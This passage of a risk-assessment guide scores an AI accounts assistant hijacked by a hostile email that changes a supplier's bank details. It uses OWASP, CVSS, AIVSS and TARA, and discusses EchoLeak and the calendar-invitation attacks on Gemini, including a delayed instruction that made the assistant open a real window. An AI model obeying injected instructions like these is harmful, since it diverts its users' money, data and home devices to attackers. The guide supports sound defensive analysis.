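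Baek and colleagues' taxonomy has the same overlap. It puts goal hijacking and prompt injection in separate rows but lists a loss of goal integrity in both. OWASP describes some of the repetition between entries in AIVSS as intentional, because real attacks combine several risks. The repetition is harmless in a reference work, where readers may look under any heading, but it causes trouble when a manager counts the entries and tells the directors that the assistant faces four serious risks, or that one new approval step has removed four.

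A simple rule prevents this:

1. Make one entry for each path in the threat model, from the attacker's way in to the harm.
2. File it under the category that best explains why the agent took the harmful action.
3. Add any other matching categories as tags, and leave the tags out of the totals.

In case A, an email diverted the assistant from its objective and caused it to make the harmful change to the bank details, so the entry goes under ASI01. The action itself was tool misuse, so the entry has ASI02 as a tag. In path 4, a planted note causes the assistant to make the second change, so that entry goes under ASI06 and has ASI01 as a tag.

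If one email both changes a bank account and sends out invoice records, the company needs two entries because the harms and fixes differ. If an attacker uses the same path against five suppliers, the company needs one entry with five incidents. Another company might file by effect and put case A under tool misuse. Its total would be the same as long as each path had one entry, but the two companies couldn't compare their totals by category.

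### First in one list and tenth in another

OWASP's agentic Top 10 puts goal hijacking first. AIVSS, also an OWASP project, puts "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation" last in a list of ten risks, whose stated order is descending severity as assessed by experts. The two lists appeared about three months apart. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current AIVSS version to 19 March 2026.

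According to an appendix to AIVSS, the Top 10 is largely based on the AIVSS categories but divides the subject differently. The Top 10 emphasises attackers' techniques and the ways agents fail, while AIVSS is meant to identify classes of vulnerability that an assessor can score. The appendix matches ASI01 mainly to goal and instruction manipulation, but also to memory and context manipulation (sixth in AIVSS) and insecure interaction with critical systems (seventh). Some of what makes ASI01 serious therefore counts towards other AIVSS entries.

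This explains only part of the gap, because another AIVSS appendix contradicts the printed order. In December 2025 the project surveyed its contributors about the relative severity of the same ten risks. They ranked access control violation highest, closely followed by insecure interaction with critical systems and by goal and instruction manipulation. Tool misuse, first in the printed list, came in a second group. Cascading failures, third in the list, ranked among the lowest.

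The contributors ranked goal hijacking in the top three, but it is listed last in the document that reports their answers. The printed order may be older than the survey, and OWASP says it didn't intend the survey to redefine the framework. The survey ranking is also imprecise, because the average scores of the ten risks spanned only 31% of the available range. Small differences of opinion could have moved a risk several places.

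Both lists also rank risks for agents in general, so their order doesn't reflect what a particular assistant can do, such as edit bank details without approval. If the company removed that permission, path 1 would disappear, but goal hijacking would keep its place in both lists. A company should use the lists to check that it hasn't forgotten a threat, and set its priorities from its own assessment.

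### How much of the threat the frameworks cover

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a March 2026 comparison of frameworks, ranked OWASP's agentic guidance first, with 65.3% coverage. The paper's method makes these percentages less useful for choosing between frameworks than they seem.

The researchers first wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters. They then had a generative AI model search it for threats that don't arise with a single, stateless model, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One specialist with a professional certificate in agentic AI did the first review, removing or revising threats that were redundant, wrongly described or out of scope. The final list has 193 threats in nine categories, and the researchers scored all 16 frameworks against each threat on a three-point scale.

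They expected an average score of at least 2. Across the frameworks, the weakest categories were non-determinism (the agent's tendency to behave differently from one run to the next), which averaged 1.231, and data leakage, which averaged 1.340. Five threats were not covered by any framework. OWASP's guidance was also the strongest for designing an agent, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was the strongest for development and operation. A team that already has an agent running might reasonably start with the Defense Department toolkit.

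The abstract also states that no framework covers a majority of any single category. This claim must use a different measure from the 65.3% figure, because a framework that covered no more than half of every category couldn't cover 65.3% of the whole. The 65.3% includes threats for which OWASP offers only moderate guidance, so the claim presumably counts only threats with the highest score.

Like the category lists, the list of threats has some overlapping items. One item describes both on-screen suggestions that run tools invisibly and chat windows that don't show which tools ran, and two later items each describe one of these again. A framework therefore gains or loses credit more than once for the same threat. Merging the duplicates would change every framework's percentage, though perhaps not by much.

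The comparison is also about multi-agent systems, while the accounts assistant is a single agent. Its most useful finding for a single agent is probably the low score for non-determinism, because it means a company that follows any of these frameworks must decide for itself how many times to repeat a test.

### The register entry for case A

A risk register is an organisation's list of the risks it knows about, with an owner for each. The entry for case A takes its fields from the process frameworks and its labels from the category lists. The title includes the harm as well as the method, because a director who sees "indirect prompt injection" may not realise that it concerns payments. The owner is the head of accounts, who can change how the company checks bank details, which the AI team couldn't do on its own.

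| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | An outsider's email makes the accounts assistant change a supplier's bank details, and the company pays the attacker |
| Threat model path | Path 1 |
| Owner | Head of accounts |
| Assets | The company's money; the supplier records |
| Threat source | An outsider who knows the mailbox address and the name of one supplier |
| Way in | An email that the assistant reads when the clerk asks it to deal with the mail |
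| Vulnerabilities | The model can follow instructions in an email; nobody approves changes to bank details |
| Predisposing conditions | Anyone can write to the mailbox; every tool runs from a single account |
| Sequence | Email → model → change to supplier record → invoice falls due → clerk approves payment |
| Harm | $8,000 on the first invoice, and any later payments to that supplier until somebody notices |
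| Security property lost | Integrity |
| Main category | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack (OWASP agentic Top 10, 2026 edition) |
| Tags, not counted | ASI02, ASI03 and ASI06; prompt injection and excessive agency (OWASP language-model list, 2026 edition); AML.T0051.001 (MITRE ATLAS); tampering and elevation of privilege (STRIDE) |
| Existing controls | The clerk approves each payment but doesn't see that the account has changed |
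| Related entries | Paths 4 and 5, which can lead to a false bank account by other routes |
| Review when | Anyone adds a tool, changes the assistant's permissions or gives it a new source of text |
| Severity | |
| Likelihood | |
| Impact | |
| Risk | |
| Treatment and residual risk | |

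## Scoring severity with CVSS and AIVSS

The Severity row in case A's register entry is still empty. Most security staff would fill it using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. OWASP's AIVSS then raises that score to account for what an agent can do. Case A scores 8.7 under CVSS and 9.4 under AIVSS, but both scores depend on choices that competent assessors could make differently.

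### How CVSS works

FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that supports incident response teams, maintains CVSS. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sets out eleven base metrics. Five describe how easily an attacker can exploit a vulnerability, and six describe the harm that results.

| Base metric | Values, most severe first | Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): where the attacker can attack from | Network, adjacent, local, physical | Network, because the attack arrives by email |
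| Attack complexity (AC): whether the attacker must get past security measures | Low, high | Low, because the mailbox has no filter for injections |
| Attack requirements (AT): whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | None, present | None, if the email works in most runs |
| Privileges required (PR): what access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high | None, because anyone can write to the mailbox |
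| User interaction (UI): whether somebody else must take part | None, passive, active | None, though this is debatable |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) | High, low, none | Integrity high, the others none |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | High, low, none | None |

The integrity loss is high even though the attacker changes only one record. FIRST allows that rating when an attacker can modify only some data but the change has a direct, serious consequence.

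The assessor writes the values as a string of abbreviations called a vector, in which AC:L means low attack complexity. Case A's vector scores 8.7, which is High. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those of 9.0 or above are Critical.

To build the scale, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared vectors representing each group, and FIRST used their answers to rank the groups and spread them over the available scores. A vector gets the score of the most severe vector in its group, minus a small amount for each step below it. The most severe vectors in case A's group also include a high loss of availability and some loss of confidentiality, so case A scores slightly lower than they do.

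A CVSS score such as 8.7 is therefore a position in an expert ranking, not a quantity of harm. FIRST also puts monetary losses outside the scope of CVSS, so the score would be the same for an $80,000 invoice as for an $8,000 one.

The base score assumes a reasonable worst case and an attacker who knows the system well, so the need to know a supplier's name does not lower case A's score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that organisations add two groups of metrics. Threat metrics cover whether anyone has published or attempted an attack, and environmental metrics cover local defences and how much the organisation depends on the system. If there were no known attempts, published attack code or attack tools, case A's score would fall from 8.7 to 6.6. The label should show which metrics the score uses. CVSS-B means base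 metrics alone, and CVSS-BT means base and threat metrics.

### Where agents make CVSS hard to apply

An assessor must first decide what the vulnerable system is. FIRST defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and set of security policies. In its example, a database that serves only a smart speaker counts as part of the speaker. The supplier database is harder to place because accounts staff use it too. The 8.7 score is for the assistant and the database treated as one accounts system. If the database is a separate system, the assessor must score the harm to it under subsequent systems and also decide whether the assistant has lost integrity by following a stranger's instructions.

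Randomness is also awkward to score. If an email works only on some runs, attack requirements are a better fit than attack complexity. FIRST states that complexity doesn't relate to the number of attempts an attacker needs. It covers measures that the attacker has to evade, such as an injection filter. FIRST's examples of attack requirements include a race condition, where an attacker may have to try several times to catch the system at the right moment. A model's variation between runs is similar in that the attacker doesn't control it.

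The attack requirements value should be "none" if the attack works in all or most cases and "present" if it works only occasionally. The assessor needs to test the attack repeatedly to know which applies. Choosing high complexity instead of present requirements doesn't change the score, because the scoring method puts them at the same level. Using both doesn't lower the score further.

User interaction matters more. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability handling, reproduces the CVSS definition on its page *User Interaction*. The metric covers whether a human user "other than the attacker", or a process that user started, must take part. Passive interaction is limited and involuntary, such as visiting a web page that an attacker has altered. Active interaction is a specific, conscious act involving the attacker's material, such as importing a file or dismissing a warning.

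In case A, the assistant reads the hostile email only because the clerk asks it to deal with the mail. On a literal reading, that is passive interaction. The argument for "none" is that the clerk makes this request every morning anyway, and another company might run the same assistant on a schedule. FIRST tells assessors to assume whatever configuration the attack needs, which supports "none" for a product that offers scheduling. The clerk's later approval of the payment doesn't count, because the attacker has already changed the record by then.

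FIRST's scoring method gives these results for case A:

| Assessor's choice | CVSS base score |
|---|---|
| One system, an email that works in most runs, no user interaction | 8.7 (High) |
| The database is separate, and only the database loses integrity | 7.7 (High) |
| The database is separate, and the assistant loses integrity too | 9.2 (Critical) |
| The email works only occasionally | 8.2 (High) |
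| The clerk's request is passive interaction | 7.1 (High) |
| The email works only occasionally, and the clerk's request is passive interaction | 6.0 (Medium) |

Each row after the first changes only the items listed in it. The attack and damage are the same in every row, but the ratings range from Medium to Critical. Anyone comparing two agent findings should therefore compare the vectors as well as the scores. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the vector with it.

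### EchoLeak's two official scores

Official assessors disagreed about the severity of EchoLeak, the attack in which an email got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak company data. Its record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two scores under CVSS 3.1, the previous version. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (Critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave it 7.5 (High).

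In both vectors, the attack works over a network with low complexity, needs no privileges or user interaction, and causes a high loss of confidentiality. They differ on two metrics. Microsoft set "scope" to changed, which means the attack harms something beyond the vulnerable component, while the NVD set it to unchanged. Microsoft also recorded a low loss of integrity, while the NVD recorded none.

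The NVD's score would have been 8.6 if it had adopted only Microsoft's choice on scope, and 8.2 if it had adopted only Microsoft's choice on integrity. Scope therefore makes the larger difference, and it depends on where the vulnerable system ends. Scope has changed if Copilot is the vulnerable component and the mailboxes and files are separate from it, but not if they are all treated as one system, Microsoft 365.

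The integrity rating is harder to explain, because EchoLeak copied data without altering anything stored. Microsoft may have counted the hijacking of Copilot's behaviour as a loss of integrity, but the record includes no reasons for the rating.

Microsoft and the NVD both rated user interaction as "none", which is also questionable. EchoLeak did nothing until an employee asked Copilot a question, and version 3.1 rated interaction as "required" if a user had to take some action first, according to the earlier definition that CERT/CC reproduces. A rating of "required" would have lowered Microsoft's score to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5. Both organisations evidently saw an ordinary question to an assistant as normal operation. The 8.7 for case A follows that precedent, although the literal reading is at least as defensible.

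Version 4.0 replaced scope with separate impact metrics for subsequent systems. The assessor must now state what the attack harms outside the vulnerable system, but still has to decide where that system ends. EchoLeak has no official version 4.0 score to show where Microsoft or the NVD would have drawn that boundary. The GCVE record had only version 3.1 scores in November 2026, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish listing for the same flaw, gave the version 4.0 severity as pending. Companies therefore also lack an official score to enter into AIVSS, which accepts only version 4.0.

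### How AIVSS adds to a CVSS score

AIVSS version 0.8 is based on the idea that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more severe. OWASP gives the example of a SQL injection flaw that scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. The same flaw is much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

The assessor scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors and adds up the scores. The last two columns show OWASP's scores for its own example of goal manipulation and a reasonable set of scores for the accounts assistant.

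| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | OWASP's example | Accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad tools with high authority | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and answers | Natural language drives plans and tool use | 1 | 1 |
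| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Acts on broad signals | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Fixed behaviour | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable decisions | Partial logs | Little visibility into decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 1 | 1 |
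| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or run code it writes | 1 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | | | **6.5** | **5.5** |

The assistant's score of 0.5 for tools is debatable. The assistant has only five fixed functions, but it can email anyone and change any field in a supplier's record.

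The factor sum goes into this formula:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The first term is 10 minus the CVSS score. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if there is a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default because attacks on agents are often written in plain language, which makes it easy to turn a demonstration into a real attack.

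The final score then includes any defences:

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1.0 by default and for absent or ineffective defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Partial defences are incomplete, unreliable or untested against realistic attacks. Defences count as strong only if they work consistently in real conditions and the company has validated them. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and applies the same severity bands as CVSS.

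### OWASP's goal manipulation example

In OWASP's example, an attacker uses prompt injection to shift the goal of a long-running online assistant a little at a time. The assistant gives inaccurate results, and monitoring doesn't notice. The CVSS score is only 2.1 (Low), with a factor sum of 6.5 and a threat multiplier of 0.97:

- Room left: 10 − 2.1 = 7.9
- Uplift: 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- AIVSS: (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.0 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 (High)

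OWASP's low starting score comes partly from a mistake, which matters because OWASP presents this as a case where the agent's abilities create most of the danger, rather than the technical flaw. OWASP sets user interaction to "active" because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", but this CVSS metric counts only the involvement of people other than the attacker. If nobody else has to take part, the value should be "none", which raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 6.3 and gives an AIVSS score of 8.6, most of it from CVSS. If the harm depends on another user asking the assistant something, the value should be "passive". The CVSS score would then be 2.3 and the AIVSS score 7.2, both close to OWASP's own.

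OWASP also sets attack complexity to high because evading the safety filters takes skill and trial and error. Evading filters counts as complexity, but needing several attempts doesn't.

The score of 1 for self-modification doesn't match OWASP's rubric, which gives that score to an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code. The assistant in the example only "updates its own goal state", which resembles changing its own prompt and should score 0.5 at most. This correction alone lowers the factor sum to 6.0 and the result to 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP advises practitioners to act on differences that cross a band boundary, but here a half-point change in one of ten factors is enough to cross one.

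The zero for tools fits the scenario, since this assistant only provides information, but it makes the example a poor guide to goal hijacking. OWASP's own description of the risk emphasises that a hijacked agent uses its authorised tools and permissions to pursue the attacker's goal. A company that copied 7.1 into its register as the standard score for goal hijacking would be using a score for an agent that can do little beyond providing information.

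The formula also gives tools no more weight than any other factor. If the example's assistant had broad, high-authority tools, the factor sum would rise to 7.5, but the result would rise by only 0.7, to 7.8. An assessor who also rescored the CVSS impact would get a larger increase, because the attacker could do more damage with those tools. Tool access therefore affects AIVSS mainly through the CVSS score, which is supposed to describe the technical flaw without the agent's amplification.

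### Case A under AIVSS

Case A starts at 8.7, so only 1.3 points of room are left:

- Uplift: 1.3 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 0.69
- AIVSS with no effective mitigation: 8.7 + 0.69 = 9.39, which rounds to 9.4 (Critical)
- With partial mitigation: 9.39 × 0.83 = 7.8 (High)
- With strong mitigation: 9.39 × 0.67 = 6.3 (Medium)

The company's only relevant defence at present, the clerk's approval of each payment, is ineffective against this attack, so the right score is 9.4.

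The ten factors make little difference to the score. Any factor sum of 2 or more makes case A Critical, and even the maximum score on every factor would raise it only to 10.0. The threat multiplier matters even less because it reduces only the uplift. Changing it to 0.50, for a purely theoretical attack, gives 9.1, whereas the equivalent change in CVSS itself lowers 8.7 to 6.6.

User interaction has a much larger effect. If the clerk's request counts as passive interaction, the CVSS score of 7.1 gives an AIVSS score of 8.6, which makes Case A High instead of Critical. The rating therefore depends more on how the assessor reads one CVSS definition than on the details of the agent.

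OWASP's advice on interpreting the uplift also works badly here. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or adding human oversight, instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. Developers can't fully patch prompt injection, and the most obvious response in Case A is to restrict changes to bank details. But Case A has a small uplift on a high CVSS score, so a reader might conclude from OWASP's advice that the company should concentrate on patching the flaw. The uplift is small only because the CVSS score already includes what the attacker can achieve with the assistant's tools.

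Randomness has opposite effects in the two systems. If the email works only occasionally, the CVSS score falls from 8.7 to 8.2 because the attack is less dependable. AIVSS adds to the score for the same variation, which it counts as non-determinism. OWASP's reason is that unpredictable behaviour is harder to test and control. Assessors should know that the same property lowers one part of the total and raises another.

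### What a "strong" label does to the score

The mitigation factor is a single choice among three labels, and it multiplies the whole score. It changes case A's score by 3.1 points, far more than the ten factors can.

The highest possible score before mitigation is 10, so a finding labelled as having strong mitigation can score at most 6.7, which rules out a High rating however bad the attack would be. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker takes over an agent and infects a company's internal systems. The example scores 9.9, but with strong mitigation it would score 6.6 and be rated Medium. Partial mitigation limits the score to 8.3, which rules out a Critical rating.

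The result can also fall below the CVSS score, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor". Case A falls from 8.7 to 7.8 with partial mitigation and to 6.3 with strong mitigation. The CVSS score is therefore not a floor, though it is reasonable for good defences to lower a score. AIVSS does set a minimum of 0.67 for the mitigation factor because, according to OWASP, no defence can fully anticipate how an agent will behave.

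That minimum can also make a score too high. If the company removes the assistant's ability to change bank details, the attack in case A becomes impossible, but an assessor who only changes the label to "strong" still gets 6.3. The assessor should instead rescore the assistant from the CVSS metrics, because the attacker can no longer cause that loss of integrity.

An assessor can also count the same defence several times. If somebody must phone the supplier before a new account number takes effect, the assessor could lower the autonomy factor, rate the mitigation as strong and reduce the integrity loss in the CVSS vector. OWASP's procedure does not prevent this. The safest approach is to score the system without the defence first, then account for the defence in only one of these places and record which.

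These labels can affect how much review and testing an agent gets before release, because OWASP suggests using AIVSS scores, together with qualitative judgement, to set the amount. A team eager to launch has an incentive to call its defences strong, so the reviewer should ask for the test results that justify the label. A register that shows 9.4 beside any mitigated score also makes clear how much the company relies on its defences.

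### What OWASP says about the numbers

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. A step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as one from 9.0 to 10.0. Practitioners shouldn't average scores across findings, and should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical.

This is sensible advice, but it undermines the formula. Subtracting a CVSS score from 10 and taking 55% of the remainder only makes sense if the distances between scores represent amounts of harm. CVSS scores come from an expert ranking that FIRST fitted to a scale, so nobody has established that the 1.3 points above case A represent any particular amount. There is also no clear reason why strong defences should remove a third of the score from every finding. People who choose the same inputs will get the same result, but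 that doesn't make it a measurement of severity.

OWASP acknowledges part of this problem. It describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

OWASP is also working on a qualitative companion to AIVSS based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SSVC uses decision trees instead of a score from 0 to 10. The assessor answers a few questions about a vulnerability, and the answers lead to a decision about how to respond. Different organisations can use different trees, since a software supplier and a hospital that uses the software face different decisions. OWASP intends companies to use SSVC alongside the AIVSS severity bands.

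This approach would suit case A, because the company mainly needs to know whether to immediately stop the assistant from changing bank details or wait for a planned update. It would not remove the disagreements, though. The US cyber security agency CISA's published SSVC answers for EchoLeak are no known exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. The impact answer changed within three days. The change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it as partial on 11 June 2025, and the GCVE record dates the "total" answer to 14 June.

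The EchoLeak example helps identify which choices to check, but one case isn't enough to measure how often assessors disagree. A company can have two people score a finding separately and then compare their vectors and factor scores line by line, because different choices can produce the same total. For example, OWASP's case of an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session also has a CVSS score of 8.7, although that attacker needs an account and can cause high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

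### The severity entry for case A

The register should include enough detail for somebody else to repeat the calculation, and the alternative reading that would change the rating.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Severity (CVSS-B, version 4.0) | 8.7, High. Ease of attack: AV:N, AC:L, AT:N, PR:N and UI:N. Harm: VI:H, with VC, VA, SC, SI and SA all N |
| Severity (AIVSS 0.8) | 9.4, Critical. Factor sum 5.5, threat multiplier 0.97, mitigation factor 1.0 |
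| Assumptions | The assistant and supplier database are one system; the email works in most runs |
| Alternative reading | If the clerk's request is passive user interaction, CVSS 7.1 and AIVSS 8.6, both High |

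## Rating risk from impact and likelihood

Case A has severity scores of 8.7 and 9.4, but its register entry still lacks a likelihood, an impact and a risk. The company can't fill those rows from the severity scores because CVSS, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, "is not a measure of risk".

A CVSS base score leaves out what a particular company stands to lose and whether anyone is likely to exploit the flaw. A high score can also reflect a lack of information. When a supplier announces a flaw without giving any details, the NVD assumes the worst and scores it 10.0.

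A flaw can cause serious technical harm but pose little risk to the business. OWASP's *Risk Rating Methodology*, a guide for ordinary applications, gives the example of a flaw that exposes all of a system's data and corrupts much of it. Its technical impact is High, which combines with a Medium likelihood to give a High rating. But the financial damage would be less than the cost of fixing the flaw, and the overall business impact is Low. OWASP prefers to use business impact where a company has a figure for it, which lowers the rating to Low.

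### TARA, from cars to assistants

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is a procedure from ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. The analyst identifies what needs protecting and how someone could attack it, rates each threat's impact and feasibility, and combines the two into a risk rating. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) adapts TARA to rate the risks that AI assistants pose to their users.

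They kept the standard's four kinds of impact and added a fifth level, critical. A threat's impact is the worst of its four scores.

| Level | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No loss | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to undo | Slight distress, as from disinformation | Non-sensitive data leaks |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Takes some effort to undo | Significant distress, or a small physical effect such as lights going off | The attacker learns the user's town or neighbourhood |
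| Severe | Under $10,000 | Takes significant effort to undo | A physical effect that could lead to worse, such as an open window | Important information leaks, such as calendar events |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | The user loses a capability, such as control of an account | Danger to life | Emails or passwords leak, or the attacker records the user live |

Likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The last three columns give the scores for two of the study's threats and for case A.

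| Factor | Scores 3 if the attack needs | Scores 0 if the attack needs | Opening a window | Phishing | Case A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools that only specialised attackers own | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | A minor understanding of computers | A group of data scientists | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | No particular moment | A chance that comes about once a year | 3 | 3 | 3 |
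| Knowledge | Nothing, or only public information | Details of how the assistant works inside | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Elapsed time | Under a day to prepare | Many months to prepare | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| User interaction | Nothing from the user | A lot from the user, such as typing in details | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Mean** | | | **2.5** | **2.17** | **2.5** |

A threat with a mean below 0.6 is Very Unlikely. Each further 0.6 moves it up one band, so Very Likely starts at 2.4. A matrix then combines likelihood with impact to give the risk.

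| | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very Likely** | Low | Medium | High | Very High | Critical |
| **Likely** | Low | Medium | High | High | Very High |
| **Moderately Likely** | Very Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| **Unlikely** | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Very Unlikely** | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

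Nassi and colleagues describe this step as multiplying impact by likelihood, but the impact levels have no numbers, so in practice the assessor looks up the risk rating.

Opening a window has a severe safety impact, because a burglar could climb in, and a critical privacy impact, because someone could photograph the user at home. The overall impact is the worse of the two, critical, which makes the risk Critical. Phishing also has a critical impact, because users may give away passwords. But it works only if the user types them in, so its likelihood is Likely and its risk is Very High.

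### The calendar-invitation attacks on Gemini

The study tested Google's Gemini assistants, which can read a user's email and calendar, control home devices and open apps on an Android phone. In most of the attacks, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The attack began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events.

Google had tried to limit the damage one compromised part of the assistant could do. A central model, the orchestrator, passes each task to a specialised agent, and only the orchestrator can start another agent, so the calendar agent couldn't open a window itself. But it passed the invitation's title back to the orchestrator, and the title contained an instruction to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then use the home agent. The orchestrator followed the instruction, and the window in a researcher's apartment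 opened.

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 attack scenarios in five classes, then rated them again assuming Google had deployed a set of defences.

| Class | Scenario | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Phishing | Very High | Medium |
| | Abusive content | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very Low |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very Low |
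| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very Low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening a window | Critical | Medium |
| | Turning on a boiler; switching lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Streaming video of the user; stealing emails; a worm | Critical | Medium |
| | Stealing details of meetings | Very High | Medium |
| | Locating the user | High | Low |
| | Downloading a file to the phone | Medium | Very Low |

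The study's headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a High to Critical risk, but the share is 71% (10 of 14 scenarios). The 73% probably comes from counting rows in the paper's table, which lists the video attack twice, once for each app it worked on.

The evidence that attacks of this kind worked is strong, because the researchers carried them out on live Google products, using their own accounts. The evidence is weaker for a few scenarios. The paper relies on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger for disinformation, and it presents phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks the team had performed.

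The ratings are the researchers' judgement. They gave every scenario except phishing the same likelihood scores, so the ranking comes almost entirely from impact. This seems too simple for the worm, which has to steal a victim's contacts, send them new emails and then succeed again on each recipient's assistant. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* takes the number of steps in an attack into account. Its healthcare example rates an injection that directly changes a treatment suggestion as more likely than one that has to hijack several stages.

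### Google's response and the second set of ratings

The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and prioritised the fixes. It added more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. It then reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that the defences worked. Google's statement also calls the techniques "theoretical", although they were used to open a real window.

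The second set of ratings assumes that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors (equipment 1), advanced skill in AI (expertise 1), details of the defences (knowledge 0) and months of preparation (elapsed time 0). The window of opportunity stays at 3 and user interaction at 2. The mean is 1.17, which is Unlikely, so no threat is rated above Medium.

That result is fragile, because the High band starts at 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise the mean to 1.33, and all six Medium threats would become High. Nassi and colleagues set the scores for before and after the defences but didn't test the defences, so the second set is best read as a forecast.

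An attack from January 2026 gives some reason to doubt the forecast. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes how the security firm Miggo hid a plain-language instruction in a calendar invitation's description and got Gemini to leak private meeting details. An attack written in ordinary language shouldn't need a cluster of processors. Android Authority reports that, according to Miggo's head of research, the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the earlier study. Google has since added further protections. The attack isn't a clean test of the forecast, though, because Google's defences differed slightly from the set that Nassi and colleagues had rated.

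### The risk rating for case A

The attacker in case A takes $8,000, which is a severe financial loss on the study's scale. Correcting the record and explaining the missed payment to the supplier would take some effort, so the operational impact is moderate. The attack has no real effect on safety or privacy. On these ratings, the overall impact is severe.

The attacker needs a laptop, some skill with wording, the mailbox address and a supplier's name, and can send the email at any time. Elapsed time scores 2, which allows up to a week to find a supplier and prepare the email. With no user interaction required, the mean score is 2.5, the likelihood is Very Likely and the risk is Very High.

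The user interaction score treats the clerk's morning request as normal operation, as in the CVSS rating. However, the TARA scale lists a request to see recent emails as an example of standard interaction, which scores 2. Changing only this score to 2 lowers the mean to 2.33 and the risk to High. But Nassi and colleagues allowed less than a day to prepare each of their attacks, and an assessor who copied both of their scores would return to a mean of 2.5 and a risk of Very High.

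If the company requires the clerk to phone the supplier about any new account number and type it in by hand, the attack needs extensive user involvement. The last factor then falls to 0, which lowers the mean to 2.0 and the risk to High.

Suppose the company instead removes the assistant's right to change bank details. A hostile email is just as likely to work, but it can only change something like a supplier's address, which is easy to correct. The impact is minor and the risk is Medium. This assumes the assistant can't change the phone number the clerk would call to check a new account. Taking both precautions also gives Medium, so the matrix doesn't show any benefit from the second.

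### What the average hides

A rating of High seems too severe if the clerk phones the supplier every time, because the attack would then nearly always fail. The other five factors describe how easy it is to send the email, and they keep the mean up however hard the last step is.

In the extreme case, an attack that scores 3 on five factors and 0 on the sixth has a mean of 2.5, which is still Very Likely. For example, an attack that anyone with a laptop and the assistant's confidential design could carry out at any time would get this rating, even though hardly anyone has the design. OWASP's methodology has the same weakness because it also averages its likelihood factors.

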